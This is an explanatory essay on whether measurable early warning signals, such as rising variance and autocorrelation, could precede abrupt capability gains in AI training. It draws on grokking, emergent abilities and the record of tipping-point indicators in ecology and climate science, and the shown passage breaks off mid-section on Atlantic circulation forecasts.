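# Early warning signals for abrupt gains in AI capability

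## Background: sudden abilities and the case for looking for warnings

An early warning signal is a measurable change that appears before an abrupt transition and not otherwise. Ecologists look for such signals before a clear lake turns murky, and climate scientists look for them before an ice sheet or an ocean current collapses. They usually track how a system's measurements fluctuate, because a system close to its tipping point tends to swing more widely and settle more slowly. AI models sometimes change abruptly too. A model can do no better than chance on a class of questions for most of its training and then get nearly all of them right. Every small model in a family can fail a test that a large one can manage. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether anything measurable precedes such gains, and most of the direct tests date from 2026.

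### One small network

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight, that nobody sets by hand. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes an untrained network as a mathematical function full of randomly chosen numbers. Training adjusts those numbers in many small steps, each meant to make the right outputs a little more likely. The error that training reduces is called the loss.

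In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, to divide in clock arithmetic. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. Excluding division by zero, there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such problems. The researchers trained the network on a random half and held back the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They compare the task to solving a Sudoku, since the network has to fill in the blanks of a table from the entries already there.

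The network got almost every training problem right in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-back half of the problems stayed near chance, with very little sign of improvement until about step 100,000. Near step 1,000,000, it got almost all of those right too. Power and colleagues used the name "grokking" for this sudden rise in accuracy on unseen data long after a network has memorized its training data.

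The climb in accuracy took several hundred times as long as the memorizing did, and it looks sudden mainly on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis. Still, it followed a long wait in which the accuracy curve showed no sign that more training would help. The loss on the held-back problems rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, so anyone watching it would have concluded that the run was getting worse.

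For another formula, x³ + xy² + y in the same clock arithmetic, the network memorized its training problems but never got further within the steps allowed, even with 95% of the table to learn from. If you had stopped both runs halfway through the wait before the first network grokked, each would have had perfect accuracy on the training set and done no better than guessing on the rest. Forecasting an abrupt gain is a larger version of the problem of telling which of these two networks was about to grok.

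Grokking also occurs outside clock division. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) lists later reports of it in logical functions and in tasks that require a network to combine learned parts in new ways. It is sensitive to the amount of training data. In one of the tasks that Power and colleagues tried, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the wait for the network to generalize by 40 to 50%. Grokking is also weaker outside toy problems. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it for handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but in a faint form and under a slightly unusual training set-up. Grokking is a convenient place to look for warnings because the experiments take little compute and the jump is large, but findings there don't automatically carry over to the models that people use.

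### Language models, checkpoints and seeds

A language model learns from text by the same kind of procedure. Its loss is its error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The difference is scale, which researchers measure in parameters (roughly, the weights) or in the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The first and longest stage of such a run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

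Nobody can repeat a large training run just to see what happened at step 40,000, so developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. They test these on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed scoring method. Each run also has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces another version of the same model.

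*Pythia* (Biderman et al., 2023) released a family of language models for research of this kind, and *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) added ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run lasted 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest at intervals of a thousand steps. The models began to give non-random answers to benchmark questions around step 1,000, just as the checkpoints become sparser. A disturbance that lasted a few hundred steps after that point could fall entirely between two checkpoints, so a search for warnings in these public models could miss it.

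### Abilities that only the larger models have

Sudden gains in language models came to be called "emergent" abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". According to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, researchers use this definition more than any other, and it covers 137 catalogued abilities. CSET points out that the wording doesn't mention suddenness, though Wei and colleagues make clear elsewhere that they don't count abilities that grow gradually with size.

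Arithmetic is a well-known example of a sudden ability. The benchmark consists of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. At 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations, the score jumped well above chance. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters. The threshold therefore depends on a model's training data and design, and improving these can lower it. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter model called PaLM beat chance, while much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had stayed near it.

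Developers have misread these curves even when they could see every point. One benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at every size up to 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its basic design was at fault and proposed a different one. But more scale was enough. Google later trained PaLM at 540 billion parameters without that design change, and it scored well above chance.

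CSET explains that overall loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, even when specific abilities appear suddenly. Developers can forecast loss better than any other quantity, but it is a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear.

### Two axes

Grokking and the arithmetic jump both appear on a chart as a long flat line followed by a steep rise, but the horizontal axes are different. Power and colleagues plot the steps of one training run, while each point in Wei and colleagues' chart is a finished model of a different size.

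Warning signals are easier to look for within a training run because a run is one system changing over time. The model's state at step 5,001 is its state at step 5,000 plus a small adjustment, so you can disturb it and see how fast it recovers, or measure how widely its loss has fluctuated over the last few hundred steps. Models of different sizes have no such shared history. OpenAI trained the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 from its own random start, not from a smaller model. There is no recovery to time between sizes, and a series of sizes has perhaps eight or ten points. Something might still change in the models just below the threshold (for instance, models that differ only in their seed might vary more), but that would need its own argument and evidence. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, calls forecasting across sizes "orthogonal" to forecasting within a run.

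An ability can also appear abruptly along one axis, training time or model size, but not along the other. Howe tested checkpoints of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 410 million parameters, on a simple copying skill. When a random sequence appears a second time in a text, the model has to continue it the way it went the first time. After about 1 billion tokens of training, none of the models had much of the skill, and by about 2 billion all five had it. The skill therefore appeared abruptly during training but showed no size threshold within this range. For three-digit arithmetic, a chart of finished models shows how the ability varies with size, but not whether the 13-billion-parameter model learned it suddenly or gradually during training.

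Some gains occur without any change to a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues mention that language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. No measurement during training could have identified when this gain occurred.

### What notice would be good for

Warnings are needed for sudden abilities that can do damage, unlike clock division or three-digit sums. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described tests of a new model from the AI company Anthropic. One test supplied a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for working exploits, programs that turn a flaw into control over the software. The model's predecessor, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic had not explicitly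 trained it to do this, and the researchers attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A month earlier, the company had written that its model at the time was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Comparing two successive models gives only two data points, and the models differ in more than size, so it is hard to tell how abrupt the gain was. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found a step up over earlier models in a field where performance was already improving fast. The case is weak evidence for a sharp threshold, but much better evidence that a developer's models can go from rarely managing a task to doing it routinely in one release, without the developer having aimed for it.

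A developer with advance warning can take precautions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The company also kept its largest planned run of that type on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs. Such measures are most useful before the dangerous ability exists, because staff and automated systems use a model inside the company well before the public does.

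Google DeepMind (2024) set out "early warning evaluations", tests that it intends to run often enough to have notice before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and Google DeepMind (2025) kept them at the core of its risk assessments. These tests work if partial ability earns a partial score, so that scores start to rise some way below the dangerous level. In the clock-division run, such a test would have shown chance-level scores for about 100,000 steps. Signals like those ecologists use are attractive because they might register a change while test scores are still flat.

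### The argument

The case for expecting such signals in AI training has five premises:

1. Some abilities appear abruptly in the model itself.
2. A gradual loss of stability precedes the change.
3. That loss of stability shows in quantities that developers can record.
4. The signal stays silent when no ability is coming.
5. The signal comes early enough to act on.

The opening premise depends mainly on the abrupt change happening in the model itself. An all-or-nothing score can make steady improvement look like a jump. If that explains the sudden gains, they result from a badly chosen metric, and there is no transition to warn of.

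The claim about stability comes from the theory of tipping points. According to *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026), most early warning signals are meant to detect critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as its current state becomes less stable. Many abrupt changes happen without this slowing. A large enough disturbance can push a system out of a stable state with no gradual change beforehand to detect. It is also unclear what "stable state" should mean for a network in training, since training deliberately keeps changing the weights.

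Even if a network does become less stable before an abrupt gain, the change can serve as a warning only if it is measurable. The classical indicators are the variance of a time series and its lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the one just before it. The loss is the natural series to try, because every training run produces it anyway. But a language model's loss is an average over all its training text, and a network about to learn arithmetic may be unstable only in the few weights that arithmetic involves. Since the loss is a single number summarizing hundreds of thousands of weights in a toy network and billions in a real one, it could easily hide the change.

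A warning indicator should stay quiet when nothing is coming, and this is the premise that is easiest to forget to test. If an indicator rises before grokking in each of a hundred runs, we still don't know whether it also rises in runs that never grok. Howe's remedy is the blocked run, a training run built so that the ability cannot form. For the copying skill, that can mean using a training text in which nothing ever repeats, or a network with too few layers. The false alarm rate is then the share of runs without the event that still trigger the alarm. Howe calls indicators that have never been tested this way "weather lore, not weather forecasting". The formula that never generalized in the experiments of Power and colleagues is a less clear case, because nobody knows whether it would have generalized after another million steps. An alarm there might be false or merely early.

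An alarm could stay silent when no jump is coming and give notice before one happens, even if the network never loses stability. For example, it could detect a component that the network has to build before it can use the ability. Early warning would then be possible in practice, although the analogy with lakes and ice sheets would fail.

Howe measures lead time as the number of training steps between the alarm and the event, and gives no credit for an alarm that comes after the event. How many steps of warning a developer needs depends on how it plans to respond. Stopping a run is quick, but hardening a research environment takes longer, and OpenAI's pause for that purpose lasted two weeks. Steps are the wrong unit for comparing model sizes, because the warning would have to come from one finished model and apply to the next, larger one before anyone has started training it.

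## Why variance and autocorrelation rise before some abrupt changes

The idea that a system loses stability gradually before it changes abruptly comes from mathematics. *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a ball in a cup. Small knocks keep the ball moving, and if the walls are steep, it soon rolls back to the bottom. If the cup slowly flattens, the ball takes longer to return after each knock and wanders further. Someone who can see only the ball can therefore tell from its movement that the cup is getting shallower.

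### A stable state that weakens

The simplest equation that behaves like this is

dx/dt = r − x²

Here x is the state of the system and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The control parameter r is the slowly changing condition that drives the system towards an abrupt change. For a lake, x might be the clarity of the water, and r would fall as phosphorus builds up.

Suppose r = 1. The speed is then zero at x = 1, and this state is stable because x returns to it after a small push. At x = 1.1 the speed is 1 − 1.21 = −0.21, so x falls back, and at x = 0.9 it is +0.19, so x climbs. The speed is also zero at x = −1, but that state is unstable. A system slightly above −1 climbs towards 1, while a system slightly below it keeps falling and does not return.

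For any positive r, the stable state is at √r and the point of no return is at −√r. As r falls, the two move towards each other, and at r = 0 they meet. Once r is negative, the speed is negative everywhere and x keeps falling. In a real system, something eventually stops the fall, and the system settles into a different state. A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in conditions makes a stable state vanish or lose its stability. Mathematicians call this kind a saddle-node or fold bifurcation.

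This equation is useful even though a lake doesn't obey it exactly. *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2016) quotes a theorem that, under mild conditions, any system in which a stable and an unstable state meet and disappear behaves like this equation close to the meeting point. The system can have many variables. *Tipping points* (Ditlevsen and Johnsen, 2010) explains that close enough to the bifurcation, the least stable direction dominates the behaviour, so a single variable can represent the whole system.

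To find how fast the system recovers, write x = √r + u, where u is a small distance from the stable state. Then

du/dt = r − (√r + u)² = −2√r·u − u²

When u is small, u² is much smaller than the other term. Dropping it leaves du/dt = −2√r·u, so a disturbance decays as exp(−2√r·t). The recovery rate, 2√r, falls to zero as r approaches 0, an effect called critical slowing down. At r = 1 a disturbance shrinks to 37% of its size in 0.5 time units, while at r = 0.04 the same recovery takes 2.5. At r = 0 this approximation gives no recovery at all.

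### Adding noise

The direct way to detect slowing down is to push the system and time its return. Researchers cannot do that to a past climate, so they rely on disturbances that occur naturally. The equation represents these as a series of small, independent random kicks of strength σ.

Over a short time dt, recovery shrinks u by a fraction 2√r·dt and therefore shrinks u² by about twice that fraction, 4√r·dt. The kicks meanwhile add σ²·dt to the average of u². The variance settles at the level where the loss equals the gain:

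variance = σ²/(4√r)

For the autocorrelation, suppose that someone records the system at intervals of Δt. Between two records the old deviation shrinks by a factor of exp(−2√r·Δt), and the new kicks have nothing to do with where the system was before. The surviving fraction of the old deviation is therefore also the correlation between one value and the next:

lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−2√r·Δt)

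With σ = 0.1 and Δt = 0.5, the formulas give these values as r falls:

| r | Recovery rate | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.0025 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.0035 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.0050 | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.0125 | 0.82 |

The variance rises fivefold and the autocorrelation more than doubles, but much of the rise comes late. Halfway to the bifurcation, the variance is up by only about 40%.

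The noise also makes it likely that the system will jump before r reaches zero. The point of no return is 40 standard deviations from the stable state at r = 1, but fewer than four at r = 0.04. Ritchie and Sieber use a standard formula for how often noise carries a system past such a point. If r stayed at 0.04, the formula gives an average wait of roughly 130 time units, or about 260 records, before a jump. This may leave little time to measure a trend just before the bifurcation.

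### The sliding-window recipe

In practice, researchers don't know r or σ and have only one series of measurements. The usual procedure follows *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012), which demonstrates it on a simulated resource under grazing. The grazing rate rose steadily over 1,000 time steps until it was just past a fold bifurcation, and the resource collapsed at about step 970.

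They first cut the series off at the collapse and checked that the points were evenly spaced. They then removed the trend by subtracting a smoothed version of the series, which left the residuals. For the smoothing, they used a Gaussian filter, a moving average that gives the nearest points the most weight, with a width of 10% of the series.

Removing the trend matters because a drifting average can be mistaken for fluctuation. In the example above, the stable state falls from 1 to 0.2 as r falls. If it falls steadily by 0.4 within the stretch of data analyzed, that drift alone produces a variance of about 0.013, more than the noise produces even at r = 0.04. A filter that is too wide leaves some of this trend in the data, while one that is too narrow follows the series so closely that it also removes the slow fluctuations that serve as the warning signal.

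The researchers then computed the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and lag-1 autocorrelation of the first 485 residuals, half of the series. They moved this window one point at a time to the end of the series and recomputed both at each step, which produced a new series for each indicator.

Kendall's τ measures how consistently an indicator rises. It is the number of pairs of values in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. The values 0.40, 0.45, 0.43, 0.55 and 0.60 form ten pairs, of which nine rise and one falls, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A series that always rises has a τ of 1, one that always falls has −1, and one with no overall direction is near 0. Only the order of the values counts, so a small, steady rise scores as high as a large one. In the grazing simulation, the autocorrelation had a τ of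 0.94.

A high τ is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their points, so the indicator drifts smoothly even when nothing is happening, and it can drift in one direction for a long time by chance. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, warn that this overlap can inflate estimates of significance, and that using windows half as long as the series leaves very few independent windows.

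To estimate the probability of getting such a trend by chance, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues fit a model with unchanging statistics to the residuals, generate 1,000 artificial series from it, and put each through the same steps. Their estimate is the share of artificial series with a τ at least as high as that of the real series. They also repeat the analysis with other window lengths and filter widths to check that the trend doesn't depend on one particular choice.

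No window length is ideal. Ditlevsen and Johnsen point out that a short window gives noisy estimates, while a long one mixes data from times when the system's stability was different. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend at least 30 to 50 observations per window. In a simulation by Ditlevsen and Johnsen, the rise in variance was easier to distinguish from chance than the rise in autocorrelation.

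The autocorrelation formula can also be used to predict the date of an abrupt change, but doing so far from the bifurcation leads to large errors, because the recovery rate is tied to r in the way the formula assumes only close to the bifurcation. The method is to solve the formula for r, track r over time, and extend its path to zero. For example, an autocorrelation of 0.82 at Δt = 0.5 implies that r = 0.04. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) reports that earlier studies made such forecasts for the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic overturning circulation.

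*Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (2025) explains that removing a trend within each window also removes some real correlation, which makes the bifurcation look further away than it is. A rising indicator is better evidence that a state is losing stability than of when it will change abruptly.

### What the derivation assumes

Both formulas depend on five assumptions:

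1. The system stays close to a stable state. The derivation dropped the u² term, which is safe at r = 1, where a typical deviation makes that term 2.5% of the one kept. At r = 0.04 it is 28%, so the approximation gets worse just as the signal gets stronger.
2. The control parameter changes slowly. It must barely move in the time that the system takes to recover from a kick, or the fluctuations will not reflect its current value. Recovery takes longer near the bifurcation, so this too becomes harder to satisfy towards the end. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, add that the noise must be much faster than the system's own recovery.
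3. The noise is constant. At r = 1, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.22 makes the variance rise fivefold without any loss of stability. The kicks must also be independent of one another, because noise with a memory of its own adds to the autocorrelation.
4. The measurements are evenly spaced. At r = 1, shortening Δt from 0.5 to 0.1 lifts the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.82, exactly the rise that slowing down produced in the example.
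5. The measured quantity responds to the direction in which the system is weakening.

The third assumption explains why it helps to look at both indicators. Louder noise raises the variance but leaves the autocorrelation at 0.37, whereas slowing down raises both. Ditlevsen and Johnsen show that if the noise is constant, the variance divided by the recovery time always equals σ²/2. In the example, this ratio is 0.0025/0.5 = 0.005 at the start and 0.0125/2.5 = 0.005 at the end. They conclude that a rise in only one indicator is not a valid warning. That rule is strict, since in a short record one indicator can rise detectably while sampling error hides the rise in the other, but other explanations for a lone rise do need to be ruled out.

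Uneven spacing between saved checkpoints can distort autocorrelation. The Pythia checkpoints, for example, become sparser early in each run, so an autocorrelation computed across that change would move for reasons unrelated to the model. A single autocorrelation value is also hard to interpret, because frequent measurement alone can make it high. For this reason, Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012), in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, use the upward trend as the warning and not the level.

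Very coarse sampling loses the autocorrelation signal. With Δt = 10 in the example, the autocorrelation rises only from practically zero at r = 1 to 0.02 at r = 0.04. The variance doesn't depend on Δt, so it would still rise fivefold, though estimating it would require enough records.

### Signals hidden among stable directions

The assumption about the measured quantity deserves the most attention here, because a neural network has so many directions in which it can move. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen worked out what happens when a measurement only partly captures the weakening direction. They call the weakening direction X and let Y stand for a stable direction at right angles to it, with fluctuations that never change. An observer records a mixture Z, at an angle θ to X:

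variance of Z = cos²θ × variance of X + sin²θ × variance of Y

The first term grows without limit as the bifurcation approaches, and the second stays constant. Unless θ is exactly 90 degrees, the signal will eventually appear, but it can appear very late.

Suppose that the instrument in the earlier example records x + y, where y is unrelated to x and has a constant variance of 0.05 and a constant autocorrelation of 0.37. As r falls from 1 to 0.04, the variance of x rises fivefold, but the variance of the sum rises only 19%, from 0.0525 to 0.0625. The autocorrelation of the sum reaches 0.46, compared with 0.82 for x alone, because it is the average of the autocorrelations of x and y, weighted by their variances.

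Suppose an alarm sounds when the variance is 50% above its starting level, the threshold Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use in their illustration. For someone measuring x alone, the alarm sounds at r = 0.44, but for someone measuring the sum, it doesn't sound until r is about 0.008. By then the point of no return is only about one standard deviation away from the stable state, so noise would almost certainly have tipped the system before the alarm sounded.

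The masking is serious only if the stable part is large. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen compared cases in which the stable part's noise was a tenth as strong as the weakening part's, equally strong, and ten times as strong. Only the strongest noise hid the signal far from the bifurcation. But a measurement of a large system can pick up many stable parts at once. Le Penru and colleagues warn that slowing down may be less pronounced in systems with many variables, and that some variables may show it while others don't. In a language model's loss, everything the model isn't about to learn could act as the stable part, y.

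Measuring the wrong quantity can remove the signal altogether. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also studied a system with inertia, like a heavy ball that keeps rolling after a push. The variance and autocorrelation of its position rise as usual before the bifurcation. But the variance of its velocity stays constant however close the bifurcation is, and the velocity's autocorrelation doesn't approach 1.

For these reasons Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen argue that the absence of a signal is not evidence of safety. They are right, but this makes the theory harder to test. If the variance of a network's loss does not rise before an abrupt gain, the network may not have slowed down, or it may have slowed down in a direction that barely affects the loss. Distinguishing between these two cases requires measurements closer to the part of the network that is changing.

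### Ice cores, sediments and water fleas

The first well-known evidence from real data came from eight abrupt climate shifts recorded in ice cores and ocean sediments, which Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues examined in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008). In the oldest, about 34 million years ago, ice caps formed on a planet that had none. The most recent was North Africa's change from savanna to desert about 5,000 years ago. The other six were two sharp warmings near the end of the last ice age and the ends of four glacial periods.

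They used essentially the method above on the data before each shift, with a window half the length of the record, but measured only autocorrelation, which rose in all eight cases. Kendall's τ was 0.83 before the ice caps formed, 0.80 before the end of the last glacial period and 0.69 before the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold spell that ended a little over 11,000 years ago. It was between 0.43 and 0.59 in three other records, and 0.27 and 0.17 in the last two.

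All eight records showed the trend, but the quality of the evidence varies a lot. The researchers compared each record with 1,000 artificial series and found that chance was an unlikely explanation for the three strongest trends, which also came from the most detailed records. They concede that about half of the eight trends could have arisen by chance. The North African record had about 30 data points before the shift, almost a century apart, and its autocorrelation was negative for much of the period. Taken together, the eight results had a probability of about 0.003 of arising by chance.

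They also ran their method on three climate models that they knew would cross a bifurcation, and got τ values between 0.87 and 0.91. So the method works when the theory's conditions hold. It is harder to establish whether those conditions held in the real climate. Ditlevsen and Johnsen object that autocorrelation could rise without a matching rise in variance only if the noise weakened in step with the system's stability, which would be quite a coincidence.

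Lenton and colleagues, who included three of the original team, later reanalysed three of the eight records. They varied the window from a quarter to three-quarters of the record, tried different filter widths, and added a second measure of how long a system's fluctuations persist. Before the end of the Younger Dryas, both autocorrelation and the second measure rose under nearly all settings. For the end of the last glacial period in Antarctica, autocorrelation rose but the second measure fell. For the third record, a warming in Greenland nearly 15,000 years ago, autocorrelation rose or fell depending on the settings. Of the three, only the Younger Dryas result therefore holds up well. The apparently strong Antarctic result, with its τ of 0.80, depends on which measure is used.

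These climate records all end in a shift, so they can't show how often autocorrelation rises when no shift is coming. A laboratory experiment can include controls for this. Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, kept replicate populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna*. They gradually worsened conditions for some populations until they could no longer sustain themselves, and kept conditions constant for the others.

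Four statistical indicators showed the approaching bifurcation as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before the populations crossed it. The populations in constant conditions did not show the same patterns. This is much stronger evidence than the climate records provide, because the researchers controlled the cause of the decline and had a comparison group. Howe's blocked runs provide the same kind of comparison in AI training.

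The experiment is less direct evidence about abrupt change, because the populations crossed a transcritical bifurcation rather than the fold used in the derivation. In the standard model of a transcritical bifurcation, which Le Penru and colleagues describe, harvesting gradually drives a population down until zero becomes its stable level. The recovery rate also falls to zero there, even though the population declines without a sudden jump. Slowing down is therefore a sign that a state is losing stability, but the change that follows can be gradual.

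Drake and Griffen also found that the signals were harder to read without the comparison group. Population sizes were still fluctuating temporarily before conditions began to worsen, and those fluctuations obscured the warning in analyses that used only the deteriorating populations. A network early in training is also far from settled, so an indicator that changes then needs a comparison group too.

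## How often these signals fail in ecology and climate science

Drake and Griffen could compare declining water-flea populations with healthy ones. Someone monitoring a lake or an ocean usually has a single record and nothing to compare it with. To judge a warning from that record, you need to know how often the indicator rises before a collapse and how often it rises when no collapse follows. For years, hardly anyone who proposed an indicator estimated either rate.

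### Detections and false alarms

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, estimated both with the help of two models. One describes a stable system, whose state X returns to a fixed level θ at a constant rate r while random kicks dB of constant strength σ disturb it:

dX = r(θ − X)dt + σ dB

The other describes a system heading for a fold bifurcation. It is a noisy version of dx/dt = r − x², in which r falls steadily as r(t) = r₀ − m·t.

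They fitted both models to three data sets:

- 40 points from a simulated population whose environment grew steadily more toxic.
- 16 points from one of Drake and Griffen's declining water-flea populations, which they picked because its variance visibly rose.
- 121 points from an Antarctic ice core, covering one of the eight climate shifts that Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues had studied.

For each data set, they then generated 500 artificial records from the fitted stable model and 500 from the fitted declining model. They knew which records were heading for a crash, so they could count the errors. They computed each record's variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window half as long as the record and measured any upward trend with Kendall's τ.

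An alarm also needs a threshold. If it sounds only when τ is above 0.8, it will rarely sound for a stable system, but it will miss many crashes. A threshold of 0.3 catches more crashes but also produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. If an indicator carries no information, the two rates are equal at every threshold.

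Boettiger and Hastings also tested a likelihood method. It fits both models to a record and sounds the alarm if the record is much more probable under the declining model than under the stable one. These were the results:

| Records modelled on | Crashes caught by variance, at 5% false alarms | Crashes caught by likelihood, at 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance, at 90% detection | False alarms from likelihood, at 90% detection |
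|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population (40 points) | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas (16 points) | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core (121 points) | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

An alarm that went off at random for 5% of all records would also catch 5% of the crashes. Rising variance was therefore practically useless on the water-flea and ice-core records, and autocorrelation did little better. The τ values of the stable records should have clustered around zero but spread across almost the whole range. In one simulation of a stable system, the autocorrelation rose with a τ of 0.7 by chance.

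Boettiger and Hastings call this a "best-case scenario" because every crash in the test came from the kind of bifurcation that the indicators are meant to detect. A real system may change abruptly in some other way, and the error rates could then be higher. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) describes fairly simple ecological models in which the usual indicators stay flat until the collapse.

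The test favoured the likelihood method even more, because the method had to choose between the same two models that had generated the records. Its perfect score on the ice-core records shows that 121 points are enough to tell those two models apart, but not that the real climate shift was a fold bifurcation. But on the simulated population, the likelihood method gave slightly more false alarms than variance did at 90% detection.

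The water-flea result doesn't contradict Drake and Griffen, who compared groups of populations. Sixteen data points from one population provide much less information, even if the variance is visibly rising.

### What an alarm is worth

The value of an alarm also depends on how common transitions are. Suppose someone uses variance to monitor 1,000 systems, 50 of which are near a transition. At the rates from the simulated population (90% detection and 49% false alarms), the alarm would go off for 45 of those 50 systems and about 466 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 511 alarms, or just under 9%, would be true.

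In general, if p is the share of systems near a transition, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

An alarm less than doubles the chance that a given system is near a transition, which was 5% beforehand. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only about 1% of systems without one are near a transition. A stricter threshold with a 5% false alarm rate makes 21% of the alarms true but detects only 25% of the transitions. To keep 90% detection and have at least half of the alarms be true, the false alarm rate would have to be below 4.7%, roughly a tenth of what Boettiger and Hastings measured.

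The figure of 1 in 20 is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real figure, but it may well be low in ecology. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites an extensive meta-analysis of field data that rarely detected ecosystems crossing a threshold in response to a small change in conditions.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on how disruptive the response to an alarm is. Boettiger and Hastings object to the statistical habit of treating a false alarm as worse than a miss, which is dangerous when the miss is a catastrophe. An AI developer could tolerate ten false alarms for every true one if it responds by running a few extra tests, but not if it pauses training for two weeks each time.

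### Records chosen because they ended in collapse

Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that testing an indicator on the records leading up to past collapses can make it look good even when it is worthless.

The fallacy gets its name from court cases such as *People v. Collins*. An expert witness testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower court convicted a man who matched it. Even if an innocent person is very unlikely to match, a person who matches may still be innocent, because several innocent people in a population of millions may fit the description. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

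Similarly, a stable system is very unlikely to collapse by chance in any one stretch of time, but researchers who search a long history for collapses will pick out the rare occasions when it did.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that recovers if it stays above a critical size and dies out if it falls below it. They held all conditions constant, so there was no approaching bifurcation to warn of. In 266 of the simulations, the population collapsed anyway because of an unlucky run of births and deaths. They applied the usual sliding-window analysis to the period just before each collapse and found that variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in the simulations as a whole.

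Autocorrelation and variance can both rise before a population collapses by chance. The further the population drifts from its normal size, the more strongly it tends to return, so it can reach the critical size only through a quick series of steps in the same direction. Each value in that series is close to the one before, which raises the autocorrelation, and far from the average, which raises the variance. Both indicators climb if the series fills a large part of the last window.

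Boettiger and Hastings do not count these as successful predictions, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still far more likely to recover than to collapse when the alarm came. Cutting the record off earlier would not solve the problem, because nobody knows where the excursion that led to collapse begins in a real record. An earlier cut would also weaken a genuine signal.

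The size of the bias varies. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial crashes, also simulated strong constant noise pushing a system from one state to another, but found no consistent warning signals. The two results are compatible, because an excursion leaves hardly any trace if it is short compared with the window or the time between measurements. The likelihood method did not show the bias in any of the 266 cases, although Boettiger and Hastings don't claim that it is immune.

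They propose running replicated experiments and counting every replicate, including those with no abrupt change. The eight historical climate records can't meet that standard, and neither can a set of training runs that someone saved because they grokked.

### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated that the circulation will collapse around the middle of this century if emissions follow the current scenario, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109. Their preprint from three months earlier gave the year as 2057 and the interval as 2034 to 2128.

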